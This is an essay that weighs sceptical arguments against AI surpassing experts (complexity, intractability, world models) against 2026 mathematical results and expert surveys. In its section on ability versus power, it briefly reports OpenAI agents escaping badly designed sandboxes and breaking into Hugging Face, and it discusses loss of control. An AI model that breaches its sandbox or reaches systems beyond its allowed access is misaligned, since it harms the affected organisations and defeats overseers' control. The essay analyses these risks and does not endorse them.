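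Many of the critics' arguments are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system with the full range of human abilities. Surpassing experts requires less, since an agent could outdo specialists at hacking, persuasion and AI research and still be unable to cook a meal. The agent also wouldn't need to truly understand anything, and loss of control depends on how it behaves. An article discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* argues that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour.

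### The argument from complex systems

The most sweeping argument comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, who hold that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Computers carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human beings are complex systems, and so are the societies and natural surroundings they live in. Such systems keep evolving, never settle into equilibrium and behave differently in different contexts.
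3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

The third step depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take a counterexample from Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, the average amount of money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But if a player wins and loses equally often, their money shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the typical player has about 52 pence.

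A machine learning model that does well on its training data can be relied on to do well on later data only if those data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate for training.

They also answer two standard arguments that such agents are possible. The first is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that the theorem shows a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it. The second is that the brain is a physical system and a universal quantum computer could simulate any such system. They reply that the claim about simulation is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. Both replies are sound, but AI developers don't need either argument,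 because they aren't trying to copy a brain particle by particle.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) is the best reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book. It distinguishes the claim that nobody knows how to model complex systems fully from the claim that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim but support it with evidence for the first. The standard example of a real impossibility proof is Turing's halting problem, where assuming that a program can always tell whether other programs will stop leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. Rapaport also doubts that AI would need a complete model, since people manage with partial and often mistaken ones. A self-driving car, for example, only has to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

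The gamble itself supports Rapaport, because it is non-ergodic and yet a few lines of code can simulate it and show that most players will lose. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. Their point about data also does not support so strong a conclusion. Good results in training do not guarantee good results later, but that does not make failure certain.

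They make the testable prediction that tests with constantly renewed material, kept out of training, will show that machines can't cope with text they have never seen. Live forecasting tournaments come close to such a test because their questions are about events that have not happened yet, and the best bots are now roughly level with professional forecasters. An earlier version of the argument, in Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), held that there can be no mathematical model of human dialogue and therefore no AGI. Models still don't talk exactly as people do, but they have out-persuaded champion debaters in text, so persuasion evidently doesn't require a complete model of dialogue.

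Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case about benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers raise scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible.

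### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to provide a formal proof. They grant that the mind may be a kind of computation and ask whether anyone could find the right program by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance:

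Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in that situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink, but not too quickly, as the length n of the situation's description grows. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so the program has to do only a little better than that. The learning method also doesn't have to work every time.

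The proof then shows that an efficient method for this task would lead to a contradiction:

1. In a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver can sample pairs of an input and a yes-or-no answer. Either some small, efficient program predicts every answer, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, which almost all experts take to mean that no method can solve large cases in a realistic time.
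3. Suppose that some method could do Dr. Ingenia's task efficiently. Give it the puzzle's pairs as though they were situations and behaviours.
4. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh pairs and keep the best one.
5. If the best program beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, so the supposed method cannot exist.

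Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades, however impressive it looks, will be a "decoy" that behaves differently from humans in a vast number of situations.

The third step is the weak point. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the data in Dr. Ingenia's task are supposed to describe human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on any data a computer can efficiently generate. That includes the output of cryptographic functions, which people design to have no learnable pattern. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on such data, and so not solve the puzzle. The theorem shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

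Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would rule out learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real data have structure, for instance because chess players follow the rules of chess, and developers choose learning methods that suit that structure.

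A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and usually need pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown the opposite, so the question is still open.

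Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people. An agent that looks for software flaws by trial and error has a different goal, and a computer can check whether each attempt has worked.

### Whether today's methods are enough

LeCun argued in 2023 that errors would compound too quickly for language models to handle long tasks. He now runs AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and is building world models instead. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, for example that a glass pushed off a table will fall and probably break. An agent can use these predictions to compare plans before acting.

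凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that LeCun argued in Seoul in October that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. He said most information about the real world is much harder to predict. As an example, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

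In lectures, LeCun has supported this view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives perhaps 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total, which is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next. People who are blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence.

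The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models generalise poorly and are unreliable. In November Anthropic's Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the result amazing but said that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge had worked with the model for months, and Marcus thinks a true AGI would not have needed him.

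In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted a remark that this is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

These critics are right that agents still do much worse at real jobs than at self-contained tasks, and that laboratory robots still depend on people to fix problems. But none of this shows that nobody will ever build agents that surpass experts. LeCun founded a company to build the kind of system that he thinks language models cannot become, and if it succeeds, such agents would come from a different kind of system. A poor grasp of the physical world is also an uneven safeguard, because it makes weapons harder to build, but hacking, AI research and persuasion in text require hardly any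 contact with physical objects.

### Mathematics as a test of the sceptics

In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not be able to do three out of five tasks in 2029. The tasks included converting arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argued that AI would not make one of the central goals of mathematics substantially easier, because the number of possibilities to search grows extremely fast.

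De Toffoli and Duede list AI's main mathematical results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, and in October it published hundreds of further solutions. The Riemann proof followed on 20 November. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the night before had asked him whether AI would need several more years to find a proof. According to him, the proof covers a generalised version of the hypothesis and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean.

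| Prediction | Who and when | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program can model human dialogue | Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Models out-persuade champion debaters in text, without a complete model of dialogue |
| AI will not convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form in 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Claude has done it for Fermat's Last Theorem, though "arbitrary" is a higher bar |
| AI will not work as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen in 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Looks safe so far; LeCun said in October that robots still need training for their tasks |
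| AI will not make a central goal of mathematics much easier | *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, 2024 | AI has solved hundreds of open problems |
| 5% chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 | Forecasters, summer 2026 | AI has solved two |
| AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 | Forecasters, one week before the proof | Proved on 20 November |

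The 2024 argument about mathematics has much the same fault as the intractability proof. Finding proofs may be infeasible for mathematical statements in general, but an AI only has to prove the particular ones mathematicians care about.

Marcus's point about human guidance limits what the Riemann proof shows about AI working alone. But the proof is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar text, because no training data could have contained the proof.

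De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, and that these AI proofs do not. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages. The organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library are nevertheless fully confident that it is correct. The objection is serious for mathematics, but it gives no reassurance about controlling AI, since an exploit works whether or not anybody understands it, and people would find it harder to stop a plan they could not follow.

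### From proofs to politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, draws the widest conclusion from the Riemann result. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That is plausible for hacking and much of programming, where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked.

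Feedback comes far more slowly in politics. If checking a step in a proof takes a minute, an agent can check 1,440 steps a day, or about 2.1 million in four years. A party leader who makes a coalition deal may have to wait a full four-year parliament to learn whether it was wise. Even then, nobody can rerun those years with a different deal to see what would have happened.

Some parts of politics give quicker feedback, however. A persuader can find out within minutes whether someone's opinion has moved, and a forecaster can find out within weeks how a member of parliament voted. These are the parts where AI has already matched or overtaken experts, which fits Yudkowsky's rule. AI has not shown comparable skill in deciding which fights to pick or when to break with an ally.

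Skill at mathematics could in principle carry over to that kind of judgement, but there is little sign of it yet. Models got much better at proofs in 2026, but the newest ones still scored near or below chance at choosing between safety research proposals.

Slow feedback also limits human strategists. A prime minister may form only a handful of governments, so even the best strategists have learned from very few examples and may be well short of what is possible. Surpassing them might be easier than the lack of training data suggests. But people also draw on a lifetime of dealing with other people, which partly makes up for the shortage.

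### How far away, according to experts

People who think such agents are possible but distant can point to a long record of premature optimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, and almost seventy years later they still don't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a more recent example from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive "as soon as 2026 or 2027". That period isn't over, but in late 2026 the best agents still fall short of an ordinary freelancer on most projects. Progress may also depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, or slow down as improvements get harder to find.

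The best reply is that forecasts have recently underestimated progress. One week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters expected it to take about nine more years. That is a single problem in a field where results are unusually easy to check, but the length of software tasks that agents can complete has also grown faster than expected.

Surveys of researchers do not settle whether such agents will be built. In the largest well-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals were questioned in 2023. It asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

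Other participants estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so this forecast should be close to the one for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The difference in wording changed the forecast far more than a year of AI progress did.

In a survey published in 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The question was only about current approaches, though people often quote the result as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone who expected a new method to succeed within five years could have given the same answer. It is also unclear whether the reinforcement learning behind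 much of the recent progress counts as scaling up a current approach or as a new one.

Both surveys predate the results of 2026, but newer ones would have some of the same problems. Most AI researchers have no special knowledge of diplomacy or weapons production, so their expertise covers only part of the question. Some have careers or companies that depend on the answer, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Above all, machines have never surpassed experts in general, so nobody has a track record of predicting when they will.

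The most distinguished researchers disagree as well. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In 2024 Bengio reported that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Such wide disagreement is a good reason not to be confident in either direction, but averaging the experts' answers would not show who is right.

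### Ability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction about a ceiling on forecasting has held so far, argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that what an AI system can do differs from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A brilliant strategist with no money, office or allies has little power, and people can decide how much of each to give a machine. They also expect useful applications to lag behind new AI methods, and widespread adoption to lag further behind, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Meanwhile, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

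Amadori and colleagues group such views under the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. Of the four positions, this is the hardest to refute with test scores, because high scores are consistent with it. It also fits much of the evidence, since AI cannot sign a treaty and weapons still require materials and factories.

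However, institutions can slow down only those who need their permission. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them first. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes. He may be right, but one of the world's leading AI developers built the sandbox. If such companies can't reliably limit an agent's access, the distinction between ability and power offers much less protection.

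Adoption has also been quickest in AI development, the field that matters most for the claim. At Anthropic, for example, Claude already writes most of the code. AI companies don't have to wait for regulators, customers or other industries before using their own models for research, and competition gives them a strong reason to hurry. Competition could also persuade a government to hand military planning to AI if it believed a rival had already done so.

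In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", which they described as AI able to do essentially everything that people can. They also agreed that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen soon, so they disagree with the AI 2027 team largely about timing and about how much people will let AI do before strong AGI arrives.
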